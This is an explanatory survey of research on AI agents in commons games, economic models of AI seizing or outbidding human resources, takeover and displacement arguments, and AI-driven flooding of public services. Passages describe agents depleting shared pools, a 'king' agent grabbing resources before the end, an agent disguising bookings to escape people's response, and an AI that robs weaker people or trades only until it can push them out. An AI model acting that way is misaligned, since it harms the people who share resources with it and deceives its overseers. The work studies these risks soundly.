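The lake with five fishers comes from GovSim, a test for agents based on language models, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Each month, five copies of the same model privately choose their catches, which are then made public, and the agents can talk. The lake dies if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run counts as a survival if the lake lasts 12 months. In a second game, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In a third, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of a shared river. The arithmetic is the same in all three games, and the instructions encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

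GPT-4o, the best model of 2024, survived in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 46.7 per cent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent, while most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month. Overuse rose by 22 per cent when Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models that survived most often.

Most of the failures seemed to come from poor foresight. Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch in separate tests also kept the resource alive longer. When each agent's memory included a sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource lasted about four months longer on average. The added sentence is a version of the moral question "what if everybody did that?", but it also supplied the threshold that many models couldn't calculate.

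One variation tested selfishness more directly by adding a newcomer to four established agents after three months. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, though in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to cooperate.

On these results one would expect better models to be better neighbours, because they can see further ahead. Later experiments give a mixed answer.

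### Do stronger reasoners conserve more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that contribute to a shared good instead of harvesting one. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members split it equally. When all seven shared one pot, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to its giver, so an agent earned more by keeping it unless others responded to its choice. Agents could also join a group whose members could fine and reward one another.

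Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, gave 18.7 tokens on average, and GPT-4o gave 13.7. OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave much less, with o1-mini averaging 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for groups that mixed GPT-4o with o1. Reasoning reduced both cooperation and the punishment of those who broke norms, and the groups ended up with less.

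More reasoning does not necessarily make models selfish. o3-mini's contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 12.6 at the high one. The high-effort groups still earned the least of any tested, possibly because they had the highest ratio of fines to rewards among the models, and each fine took one token from the giver and three from the receiver.

By 2026 this contrast had disappeared in one-off games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four dilemmas, including one where a player can give up a payoff of 1 to give the other player 2. All six defected, like the earlier selfish models, with or without reasoning. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts that moved payments between them or delegate the choice to a mediator. They also cooperated more when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but much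 of that gain disappeared when partners changed. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, even when they cooperated.

A renewable resource is a fairer test of whether a far-sighted agent looks after what it needs than a one-off game, which has no future to plan for. In the equal-power version of a game from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a pool that regrows. GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 kept the pool going in all five runs, as did the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning model o4-mini did so in two. This game makes restraint fairly easy, since each agent also earns a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool.

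Agents did worse in the simulated energy community in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of a model play households that produce spare electricity by day and need more at night. They can store some privately, switch off flexible demand, or draw on a shared reserve that regrows like the fish stock in Clark's problem. The prompt includes an instruction for each household to keep its own supply going and a note that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for everyone, but no request for restraint. The agents can't talk to each other.

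Together the households need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve if they switch nothing off. When the reserve could regrow by 11 or more, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all left it in good condition. When it could regrow by at most 9.17, they asked for about 1.2 times that amount in the early rounds, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it regrows fastest. This hurt the agents themselves, who then had a smaller reserve and bought more expensive grid power.

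Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested players would do in the same conditions. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, such players preserve the reserve even when it is scarce, but at 0.90 they deplete it at least as much as the language models did. So the models behaved like Clark's impatient owner, though nobody had given them a discount rate. These were mostly small, cheap models working at low reasoning effort, and larger ones may do better. But the prompt contained the facts they needed, including that a loss would come back to them, and they didn't reliably act on it.

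### Saving the lake and saving the fishers

An agent can also look after a resource at the expense of the people who use it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave GovSim's fishers the power to make laws. In this version, each agent needs 7 units of fish a month and drops out for good if it can't cover them. Agents write laws as short programs, preview their effects and vote on them. The laws can cap catches, move savings around or expel a member.

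With plenty of fish, law-making raised the share of runs that lasted the full term without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rehm then let the lake shrink until it could yield only 28 units a month, when five agents need 35. The share fell to 2.5 per cent. Extended reasoning raised it to 27.5 per cent, or 11 runs out of 40, and in all eleven the agents had reduced the group's membership. Giving the group a common treasury of 100 units worked equally often, but in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents remained at the end.

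In this case, thinking harder helped save the lake by displacing some of its users. Displacement may be the only way when there isn't enough for everyone, but the treasury runs show that the agents could share when they had something to share. The agents also gave more weight to a loss when they could see who would suffer it. When the preview of an expulsion law named the agent that would be removed immediately, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the same removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview didn't show anyone being removed, 55 per cent were.

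In *Kant-Q* (2026), agents that learned by trial and error and were rewarded for the whole group's catch kept the fish stock in the GovSim lake from collapsing for all 12 months. They caught 113 tons each on average, out of a possible 120, but the catch was divided quite unequally, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 means equal shares. As with the farm at k = 1, giving everyone's interests full weight doesn't determine how much each agent gets. When the learning method made all agents choose the same action, each caught 120 tons.

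### The bandit who settles down

The fishers on the lake are rough equals, but a very capable agent might be more like a ruler among subjects. Economists have also asked what restrains a ruler whom nobody can punish. In 1993, Mancur Olson answered by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything, since the next gang will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who robs the same villages every year, wants them to have something worth taking, so he leaves them seed corn and keeps other bandits away.

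Martin McGuire and Olson turned this into a formal model in 1996. A ruler who takes a share t of other people's output also loses a share t of any output he destroys, so he weights their losses by k = t. If the farm with the dam belongs to a ruler who taxes everyone downstream at one half, he chooses m = 3 out of self-interest alone.

A ruler has reason to look after what he taxes only if he expects to stay in power. Olson pointed out that a ruler who fears losing power soon will seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would bring him in the time he has left. He is making the same comparison as someone choosing between selling the fish for 100 and waiting for 5 a year.

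Borah's study includes a test of this kind, adapted from an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people in 2011. Three "peasants" may each take up to $30 from a $120 pool. A "king" sees what they took and can then take as much of the rest as he likes. Players get a third of a point for each dollar they take, and each of the four players, including the king, gets a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. What remains then doubles, up to $120. A king who takes the full $120 in the first round gets 40 points and ends the game. If nobody takes anything, he gets 30 points in each of 12 rounds, or 360 in total.

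Despite that incentive, adding a king cut survival rates by an average of 72.7 per cent across eleven models. GPT-4o's pool survived in all five runs. GPT-5's survived in none and lasted 3.8 rounds on average, while GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 per cent of what the peasants had left and ended the game in the first round. Ignorance of the better strategy can't fully explain these results, because in separate tests the models picked the strategy with the higher long-run payoff at least 92 per cent of the time. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that reached the end, the king took little until the last round and then took much more, much as Olson would predict of a ruler who did not expect to stay in power.

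Borah's king depends on the pool but not on the peasants, who produce nothing for him. Olson's ruler spares his subjects because he lives off their work, and he counts only losses that lower the output he can tax. If the dam spoils the stretch of river where retired people swim, his revenue stays the same. Let s be the share of people's losses that shows up as lost taxable output. Then k = ts, and with t still at one half the protection shrinks quickly:

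| Share of losses that lowers taxable output (s) | Weight on others' losses (k) | Dam (m) | Loss downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 3 | 18 |
| Half | 0.25 | 4 | 32 |
| A tenth | 0.05 | about 5.5 | about 60 |
| None | 0 | 6 | 72 |

An AI agent that relies on people to repair its machines, supply its data or buy its services has a reason to keep them productive, much like a "stationary bandit", a ruler who protects his subjects because he lives off what they produce. As other machines take over these jobs, the agent has less reason to protect people, even though it may depend as much as ever on its environment for things like electricity and cooling water.

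### When the others change their behaviour

People can affect an agent by changing what they do, even if the agent doesn't need their work. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that any agent that treats the world as fixed is therefore liable to go wrong. They imagine three rival AI systems in San Francisco that make phantom restaurant bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants respond by overbooking, pricing software reacts to the apparent demand, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants.

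Trivedi and colleagues extend the theory of performative prediction to agents that act many times among several others who adapt. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the theory in 2020 for forecasts that alter what they forecast. For example, a published poll may change who votes, so one has to judge a forecasting model on the population after people have reacted. Trivedi and colleagues use three definitions.

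- **Endogenous non-stationarity** means that putting an agent's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) into use changes how the environment responds or what it rewards, because others adapt to the policy.
- **The train-test-deploy gap** is J_train(π) − J_deploy(π). J_train is the total reward the policy would earn if the world went on behaving as it did in the historical data, and J_deploy is what it earns once others have reacted.
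- **A policy is self-undermining** when ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0. In words, the small adjustment that most improves its score on the old data makes its real score worse.

They prove that this happens if the others respond smoothly and in their own best interest, the patterns the agent exploits depend on the others staying as they were, and the others' responses hurt the agent enough to outweigh its direct gain.

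In an invented example, an agent makes x speculative bookings a night, each worth 10 according to last year's records, so its score on those records is J_train = 10x. Restaurants respond with deposits and overbooking, which lowers the value of each booking to 10 − x, so the agent's real score is J_deploy = 10x − x². Up to x = 5, more bookings raise both scores. Beyond that, J_train keeps rising while J_deploy falls, reaching zero at x = 10.

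An agent that foresees the restaurants' response maximises 10x − x² directly and stops at 5. It has escaped in the sense of the definition, because the proof covers only an agent that keeps improving itself against old data. Trivedi and colleagues anticipate this objection and give two replies.

One objection is that the prediction can't be done. Nobody has data on how people respond to a system that has never existed, people may react to being predicted, and there are too many of them to model together. These are good reasons to doubt a perfect forecast, especially for a large and unprecedented deployment, but the booking agent doesn't need one. A rough idea of how restaurants treat no-shows would bring it close to 5. It may not even need foresight, because Perdomo and colleagues showed that a predictor that keeps retraining on fresh data will stabilize if people's reactions are mild enough.

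The other reply is about legitimacy. Open societies expect people to be able to contest decisions that affect them, and accurately forecasting their behaviour does not give them that ability. This seems right as a moral objection but is weaker as a prediction about agents, because a lack of legitimacy restrains an agent only if people who reject an arrangement can resist it or leave.

Neither formula includes the diners who can't get a table. An agent with foresight knows that the restaurants' reaction will lower its score, and it will limit that loss in whatever way is easiest. It could make fewer bookings, or it could disguise them. If disguise halves the restaurants' response, the real score becomes 10x − x²/2, and the best number of bookings doubles to 10. An agent might also weaken people's objections. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term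 "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it.

Adaptations don't always hurt the agent, either. Regular users of satellite navigation, for example, form weaker mental maps and come to need it more. Trivedi and colleagues count this as self-undermining because the system now serves a less capable population, but a company that sells navigation might welcome it because dependent users are loyal customers.

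The agent also benefits when people react slowly. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while new habits, skills and laws take months or years. Such slow reactions matter little to an agent that heavily discounts the future or has a short deadline. If the restaurants take a year to change their booking rules and the agent's contract runs for one summer, it can rely on last year's records and book as many tables as it likes.

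## When would people be pushed out instead of traded with?

The restaurants could respond to the booking agent by requiring deposits because it needed their tables and had no way to seize them. An agent with other ways of getting what it wants doesn't have to accept such terms. It may be able to take a resource by force or trickery, or pay more for it than the present users can afford. It may also outcompete those users at what they do, so that they gradually lose their place without anyone deciding to remove them. A protection against one of these may be useless against another. For example, a law against theft doesn't help a tenant whose rent has doubled.

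### Taking from the weakest first

Economists normally assume that people keep what they own until they agree to part with it. In 2007 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein dropped that assumption and described a "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one holds. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) adds an AI system to this economy. Each person in the model has a strength s between 0 and 1 and holds resources f(s). Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without spending further resources, and the weak can't band together.

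If the AI starts out stronger than everyone and can always use more, it ends up with everything. But a newly started system has no special means of seizing things, so Gans makes it pay for its strength. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. The AI chooses y to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

which is everything held by people weaker than y, minus the cost of becoming that strong. Gans's Proposition 2 gives two conditions under which the AI goes all the way to y = 1 and takes everything. The first implies the second, so only the second matters: f(s) > c′(s) for every s. In words, at every level of strength, the next people along hold more than it costs to overpower them.

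Suppose the resources add up to 1 and people of every strength from 0 to 1 hold equal amounts, so that f(s) = 1. If reaching strength y uses y² of resources, the AI takes y from the people weaker than it and ends up with y − y². Extra strength brings in resources at a rate of 1 and uses them at a rate of 2y, so the AI stops at y = 1/2. It has taken half of the resources, used a quarter to become strong enough, and kept a quarter. If reaching strength y uses only 0.4y², extra strength uses resources at a rate of 0.8y, which stays below 1 all the way to y = 1. The AI then takes everything, uses 0.4 and keeps 0.6. It also takes everything if strength uses 0.5y² or any smaller multiple of y², so halving the resources needed can cause the stronger half of the population, who had lost nothing, to lose everything.

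The jungle model has no trade, but we can add it by letting the AI also buy resources with services that cost it 0.6 for each unit it receives. The AI now robs a person only if overpowering them costs less than 0.6. When strength costs y², it robs the weakest 30 per cent and buys from everyone else. When strength costs 0.4y², it robs the weakest 75 per cent and buys from the rest. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected, the same agent with the same goal trades with some people and robs others, depending on which is cheaper. Making trade cheaper also protects people. If the services cost the AI only 0.2 per unit, it robs 10 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

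The model's least realistic assumption is that people can't band together. In most countries rich and poor can call the same police, so an AI would have to outmatch the police before it could rob either. Suppose this shared protection has strength 1, so the AI must use up c(1) before it gets anything. If c(y) = y², that equals the whole prize, so the AI leaves everyone alone, including the weaker half it would otherwise have robbed. If c(y) = 0.4y², the AI uses up 0.4 and still takes everything, as before.

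A period of honest trade is weak evidence about what comes later. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect a deal with an AI bent on preserving itself to last only until the AI can do without it. They note that deals between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Gans points out that an AI that starts with nothing has to get its first resources using almost none, and that philosophers usually imagine it doing so by persuading people or trading services with them. At that stage, an agent that intends to trade forever could look much the same as one that is waiting until it can push people out more easily.

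### Would an AI trust its own helper?

Gans thinks the AI might not take everything, even where it would benefit from doing so. He adds the assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in gaining strength.

An AI that wants paperclips is then in the same position as the people who built it. Gans says that a maker faces a control problem when three conditions hold: the machine's interests differ from the maker's, it is stronger than the maker, and it wants more resources than the maker and everyone weaker hold between them. A helper built to gather strength meets all three. Once running, it would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of some. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on, which is Gans's Proposition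 3. The AI can still employ research helpers, because they have no power to take anything and, for the same reason, wouldn't switch on a strength-gathering helper themselves.

The argument applies the pessimists' main premise, that nobody can control a stronger machine with different goals, to the AI itself, but it fails if the AI can build a helper that shares its goal. Gans considers a helper whose only purpose is to hand resources over to its maker. He replies that the helper could never be certain its job was done, and since switching off can't be undone, it would keep using resources its maker wanted for paperclips to gain strength. He may be right, but this amounts to saying that aligning a powerful AI is hard, and a system able to overpower humanity may be better at it than people are. Making copies could be easier still. Two copies that both want more paperclips to exist have no conflict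 of interest, and Bengio and colleagues note that an AI could run as many copies as its computing resources allow. This is awkward for alignment research, because any method that lets people build loyal machines would also let a machine with a bad goal build loyal helpers.

The argument also fails if the AI can strengthen itself directly. Gans concedes that Proposition 2 would hold again if an AI could improve itself while keeping its goal, and he leaves open whether such an AI could exist. Some ways of gaining strength don't seem to require that kind of self-improvement. An agent can become stronger by writing a better program for breaking into computers or by renting more processors, and neither the program nor the processors have goals of their own.

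If AIs did restrain themselves in this way, Gans concludes, they would get resources only by voluntary trade. But voluntary trade can still leave people worse off, which Gans rules out. Whoever sells a field to the AI presumably gains, but the farmer who had been renting the field loses it and had no part in the deal.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists are less worried about trade with machines, even those that are better than people at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than another producer would. So even a worker who is worse than everyone else at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

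Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; reposted with clarifications in 2026) that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI does the work better. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide either an hour with an AI doctor, worth $1,000, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. An hour with a human doctor is worth $200. It makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and hire the human doctor, even though an hour with the AI doctor is worth five times as much.

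According to Smith, this argument still holds if AI becomes cheaper, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for it. But the argument requires AI to face some limit that people don't share, such as computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same point by contrasting people's limited time with AI's limited computing power.

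Energy is different because people need it too. Horses disappeared from cities despite their comparative advantage in pulling things, because the land under their stables and the labour of looking after them had become more valuable in other uses. Smith accepts that AI could likewise raise the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or even food, but he considers this unlikely. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so factories rather than energy may limit AI, and governments would probably step in before people starved. In the repost, he says that the economic danger of AI is the land and energy it could use up, and he favours some legal limit on data centres.

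In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, Steve Newman objects that the theory of comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that break down once AI is strong enough. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes a point that seems more damaging, that comparative advantage can hold in full while wages collapse. The theory shows that people are better off trading at prevailing prices than not trading, but not that they can live on what they gain.

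### What a wage can buy

Suppose a woman needs 10 units of energy a month, including what goes into her food and heating, and her monthly wage is 60. At a price of 4 per unit, she can buy 15 units. If the users of AI systems bid the price up to 8, her wage buys only 7.5. She still gains by working, since without a wage she could buy nothing. Her neighbour does the same job for the same pay, but he also owns part of a solar farm that yields him 5 units a month. At the new price those units are worth 40, so his income is 100, which buys 12.5 units.

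In general, someone with wage w who owns e units of supply can afford w/p + e units at price p. With a wage of 60, this gives:

| Price of energy | Owns nothing | Owns 5 units | Owns 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The woman falls short once the price passes 6, and her neighbour once it passes 12. Nobody who owns 10 units ever falls short. They are all equally productive, so at a given wage, whether they fall short depends on what they own. A higher wage would also save the woman, but only if it kept pace with the price of energy.

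*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it would. Restrepo, who sits on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, models an economy where machines can do any job given enough computing power (compute), and the stock of compute keeps growing. No employer would pay a worker more than it costs to do the same work with compute. If replicating a job takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could produce 3 units of output elsewhere, the wage can't exceed 30 units of output.

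Suppose 100 such workers share an economy with 1,000 units of compute. In the simplest version of the model, their work counts as another 1,000 units, so total output is 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 and the workers receive half of it, or 3,000. When compute has grown to 99,000 units, output is 300,000, but the workers still receive 3,000, now 1 per cent of the total. Restrepo cites estimates that world computing capacity, now around 10²¹ operations a second, might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. At that level, labour's share of output would be negligible.

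Ricardo's principle doesn't prevent people from being pushed out, and it doesn't imply that machines and humans would each specialise and leave the rest to the other. If machines kept expanding their part of the work while the human part stayed fixed, any human work that economic growth needed would become a bottleneck, and it would be profitable to automate it. Restrepo compares machines to a very large country trading with a small one. The large country makes both goods, so it sets the price at which the small one can sell. Some work may stay with people because growth doesn't depend on it (he suggests hospitality and live performance), but it would pay less than the cost of automating it, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

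Restrepo and Smith disagree on this point. Smith expects the cost of diverting AI from its best use to rise without limit as society grows richer, pulling human pay up with it. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant as compute becomes plentiful, and so does pay. In another version of his model, AI speeds up science. Its equations imply that each unit of compute becomes more productive over time and that wages rise with that productivity, so Smith may be right about pay measured in money, although the wage still buys at most the same 10 units of compute.

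The difference matters for anything that both machines and people need. Restrepo uses "compute" to mean, where appropriate, a combination of computing and energy. If energy made up most of the cost, a worker's pay could buy no more energy than a machine would use to do the same job. The woman earning 60 when energy costs 8 per unit is in that position if a machine could do her month's work with 7.5 units. If engineers cut the machine's consumption to 5 units, she could earn at most 40 at that price. She would then be even further from earning enough to live on, although her work would be as useful as before.

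Restrepo is more optimistic about workers as a group. He shows that total wages never fall below their level before AI, because any group of workers could in principle withdraw to a zone without it and produce what they used to. A competitive market has to pay them at least that much to stay. As he says, the proof requires labour and compute to be the only scarce inputs. But a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He answers that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that the sum of wages and the returns on land and other scarce inputs would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is correct about the total, but a tenant whose rent goes up doesn't share in her landlord's gain.

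In *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Anton Korinek (2018) treats both humans and machines as users of output that need some of it to keep going. His "absorption frontier" shows every combination of human and machine numbers that an economy can sustain. More machines mean fewer people when machines are unproductive, but allow more people once machines are productive enough. A machine that uses 3 units of output and adds 2 leaves less for everyone else, while one that uses 3 and adds 5 leaves more. But the frontier only shows what is possible, and the extra 2 units may not reach other people, since they could go to the machine's owner or into more machines. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek warns that superintelligent machines or artificially enhanced humans could command so many scarce resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence,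 in a modern version of the trap that Thomas Malthus described.

### Species that share a niche

People can also lose their place to a more successful competitor that never takes or buys anything from them. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. If two species depend on the same scarce resource in the same stable environment, the one that uses it better will eventually replace the other, even if its advantage is small. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* on the same food, and one of them died out. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. The outcome depends on how much the two species overlap in what they use.

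A simplified version of the ecologists' equations shows how differently from machines people would need to live to avoid being pushed out. If some land can support 100 families without machines, and each machine uses up the room of α families, then M machines leave room for 100 − αM families. Here α measures how much the needs of machines and people overlap. With 200 machines, an overlap of 0.3 leaves room for 40 families, and an overlap of 0.6 leaves room for none. With 1,000 machines, an overlap of 0.1 is enough to remove everyone. Living differently from the machines therefore protects people only if something limits the number of machines, or if the overlap shrinks as fast as that number grows.

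Bengio and colleagues think people are vulnerable to being pushed out. A predator would harm itself by hunting its prey to extinction, because it lives off the prey and occupies a different niche. AI systems, by contrast, "are explicitly designed to occupy ours", since developers build them to do work that people do. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare these systems to invasive species, whose advantages can reduce a native species' role or drive it to extinction.

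Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how such competitors could arise without anyone wanting them. AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the ones that succeed. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so on average it earns less. Firms that use the less scrupulous agent gain an advantage, and other firms imitate them. Hendrycks argues that if some developers build considerate agents, those agents will lose out. The process could also be very fast, because a new generation of software may take minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

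### Invaders or livestock?

The comparison with invasive species mixes up competition for roles with competition for resources. Developers do aim AI systems at human jobs, but Gause's *Paramecium* died out because it ran short of food. A radiologist who loses her job to a program has lost a role, but the program doesn't compete for her food. The resources that machines and people both use are mainly energy, land and water, and machines may not strain those very much if Smith is right that chip factories are the real limit. Losing a role can still mean losing a living, because most people depend on their jobs for income. But people, unlike native species, can own the systems that replace them and collect the profits. The comparison therefore fits people who have only a job to live on better than those who own enough of the machines, who may do very well.

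AI systems still need people to build chips, run power stations and repair equipment, whereas an invasive species usually needs nothing from the species it replaces. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI that still depended on human labour would work through people, by influencing leaders or paying individuals and firms to do things for it. As long as AI systems depend on people, the relationship is more like the one between predator and prey, and people have the same limited protection that a stationary bandit gives his subjects.

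The best reply to Hendrycks is that people do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but so does dog breeding, and breeders can favour docility. AI development is less like blind evolution because engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, redesign whole systems at once, and borrow ideas from rival products. Even fierce competition between firms may produce obedient machines if customers want them. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

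This is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself makes machines selfish, but it is less reassuring about displacement. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the world's mammals by weight. Cattle are docile and have no wish to dominate anything, but wild grazing animals still lost their pasture when people gave it to cattle. Somebody who owns no AI and competes for land or electricity with people who do is in much the same position as the wild animals, and how well the machines obey their owners makes little difference to that person.

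Human selection also works only if people can tell which machines to keep. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study a competitive market where this fails. According to the summary in *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), firms in the model can use machines to make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines produce more than one replacement each, and firms can't reliably tell them from the rest. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This can happen without anyone being robbed, and prices don't correct it, even though they ought to steer resources towards what people want.

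Even a slight advantage in making replacements can let mutant machines take over. Suppose one machine in a thousand is a mutant that makes 1.1 replacements per round, while the others make exactly one. After 73 rounds the mutants outnumber the rest, and after 100 they make up 93 per cent of all machines. In this simple calculation, inspectors could stop the mutants from spreading by scrapping a tenth of them every round. In Ely and Szentes's market, however, anything short of perfect transparency destabilises every efficient arrangement.

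That result may depend on the paper's assumptions about the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a short post about the paper, proposes two changes: richer contracts between people and machines, and costs that rise as the machines multiply. The second would certainly be more realistic, since sites for power stations and data centres run short. But if the machines stop multiplying only because electricity has become too expensive, people also have to pay the higher price for electricity.

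## What have AI agents and AI infrastructure done to other users so far?

The losses recorded up to late 2026 are ordinary ones, and none involves a population of machines crowding people off the land. People wait longer for answers from courts and councils, volunteers spend their evenings on worthless bug reports, and one agent disrupted a group of rental businesses for more than a day. In most of these cases, a person or company made the decision that caused the loss, and the AI did little more than write a letter or copy a web page. In a few, an agent chose the harmful step itself, and those cases are better evidence about planning agents.

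### Longer queues for public services

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, asked an AI agent whether his house was in a fair council tax band. By his account in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the agent answered that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there. He believes it would otherwise have compared floor areas, downloaded past sale prices and submitted a better appeal than he could have written, all with one click from him and at a cost of about 12p.

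Loosemore worries that many public services cope with demand only because they are so tedious to use that eligible people give up halfway. Tedium doesn't stop AI agents, so people who used to give up will now apply, and he expects much of that extra demand to be legitimate.

Legitimate demand can still harm other users. Suppose that each week 300 people have claims against a public office, with one claim at each whole-pound value from £1 to £300. Applying is such a nuisance that each person would pay £200 to avoid it, so only the 100 people with claims worth more than that apply, which is exactly as many as the office can handle. If agents cut the nuisance to the equivalent of £20, 280 people apply each week. The backlog then grows by 180 claims a week, and after ten weeks a new applicant waits 18 weeks for an answer. Each claim may be valid, but it delays everyone behind it, and the applicant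 may never learn of this externality.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as AI agents causing a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. The paper uses "agent" loosely, to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web, so most of its cases don't need a planning agent.

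A language model searched for cases across 13 areas of government in 12 countries and found 2,288 candidate services. Further model calls filled in and criticised each record, and the first author decided which to keep. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government body or reputable outside source that publicly attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one candidate in twenty met all three conditions, mostly because nobody had publicly attributed a change to AI. The remaining 84 cases came from 11 countries, and in 58 of these cases officials themselves had attributed the change to AI.

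Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 of the cases, more than any other area. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most of the people involved acted in good faith, but a few did not, such as applicants in Brazil who used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefit.

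In 87 per cent of the cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that had become easy to produce. People had a language model write the submission and handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. They may have missed some, because officials can recognise generated prose in a long letter but can't tell whether a person or an agent ticked the boxes on a form.

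The study can't establish how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. It collected only positive cases, only 25 of them include figures over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials would have to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is a little too strong, because officials in different countries read the same headlines, and an office with a backlog may find AI a convenient excuse. Still, a clerk who receives a 4,000-page letter has more evidence than headlines alone.

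### Which services are exposed, and who gets shut out

The same study offers a risk matrix of 13 factors. Some bear on how likely a flood is, others on how much damage it would do. The main ones come down to these questions:

| Question | More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Can people easily get an AI that does the job? | A free chatbot is enough | It takes an expensive agent |
| How do people apply? | Online, in free text of any length | In person |
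| How hard was it to apply before? | Very hard, so many people never did | Easy |
| How often can one person apply? | Without limit | Once a year, as with a tax return |
| What does success bring? | Money | Little of direct value |
| Can the office process simple cases automatically? | No, staff read each one | Yes, with standard data and digital identity |
| Must the office answer every request? | Yes, by law | No |
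| Does the budget assume that many people won't claim? | Yes | No |

On this basis, Schmitz and colleagues expect the most trouble in services where applicants can gain a lot and applying used to be hard, such as civil courts and tax offices. The list is sensible, but they haven't tested whether the factors predict trouble, and they didn't place their 84 cases in the matrix.

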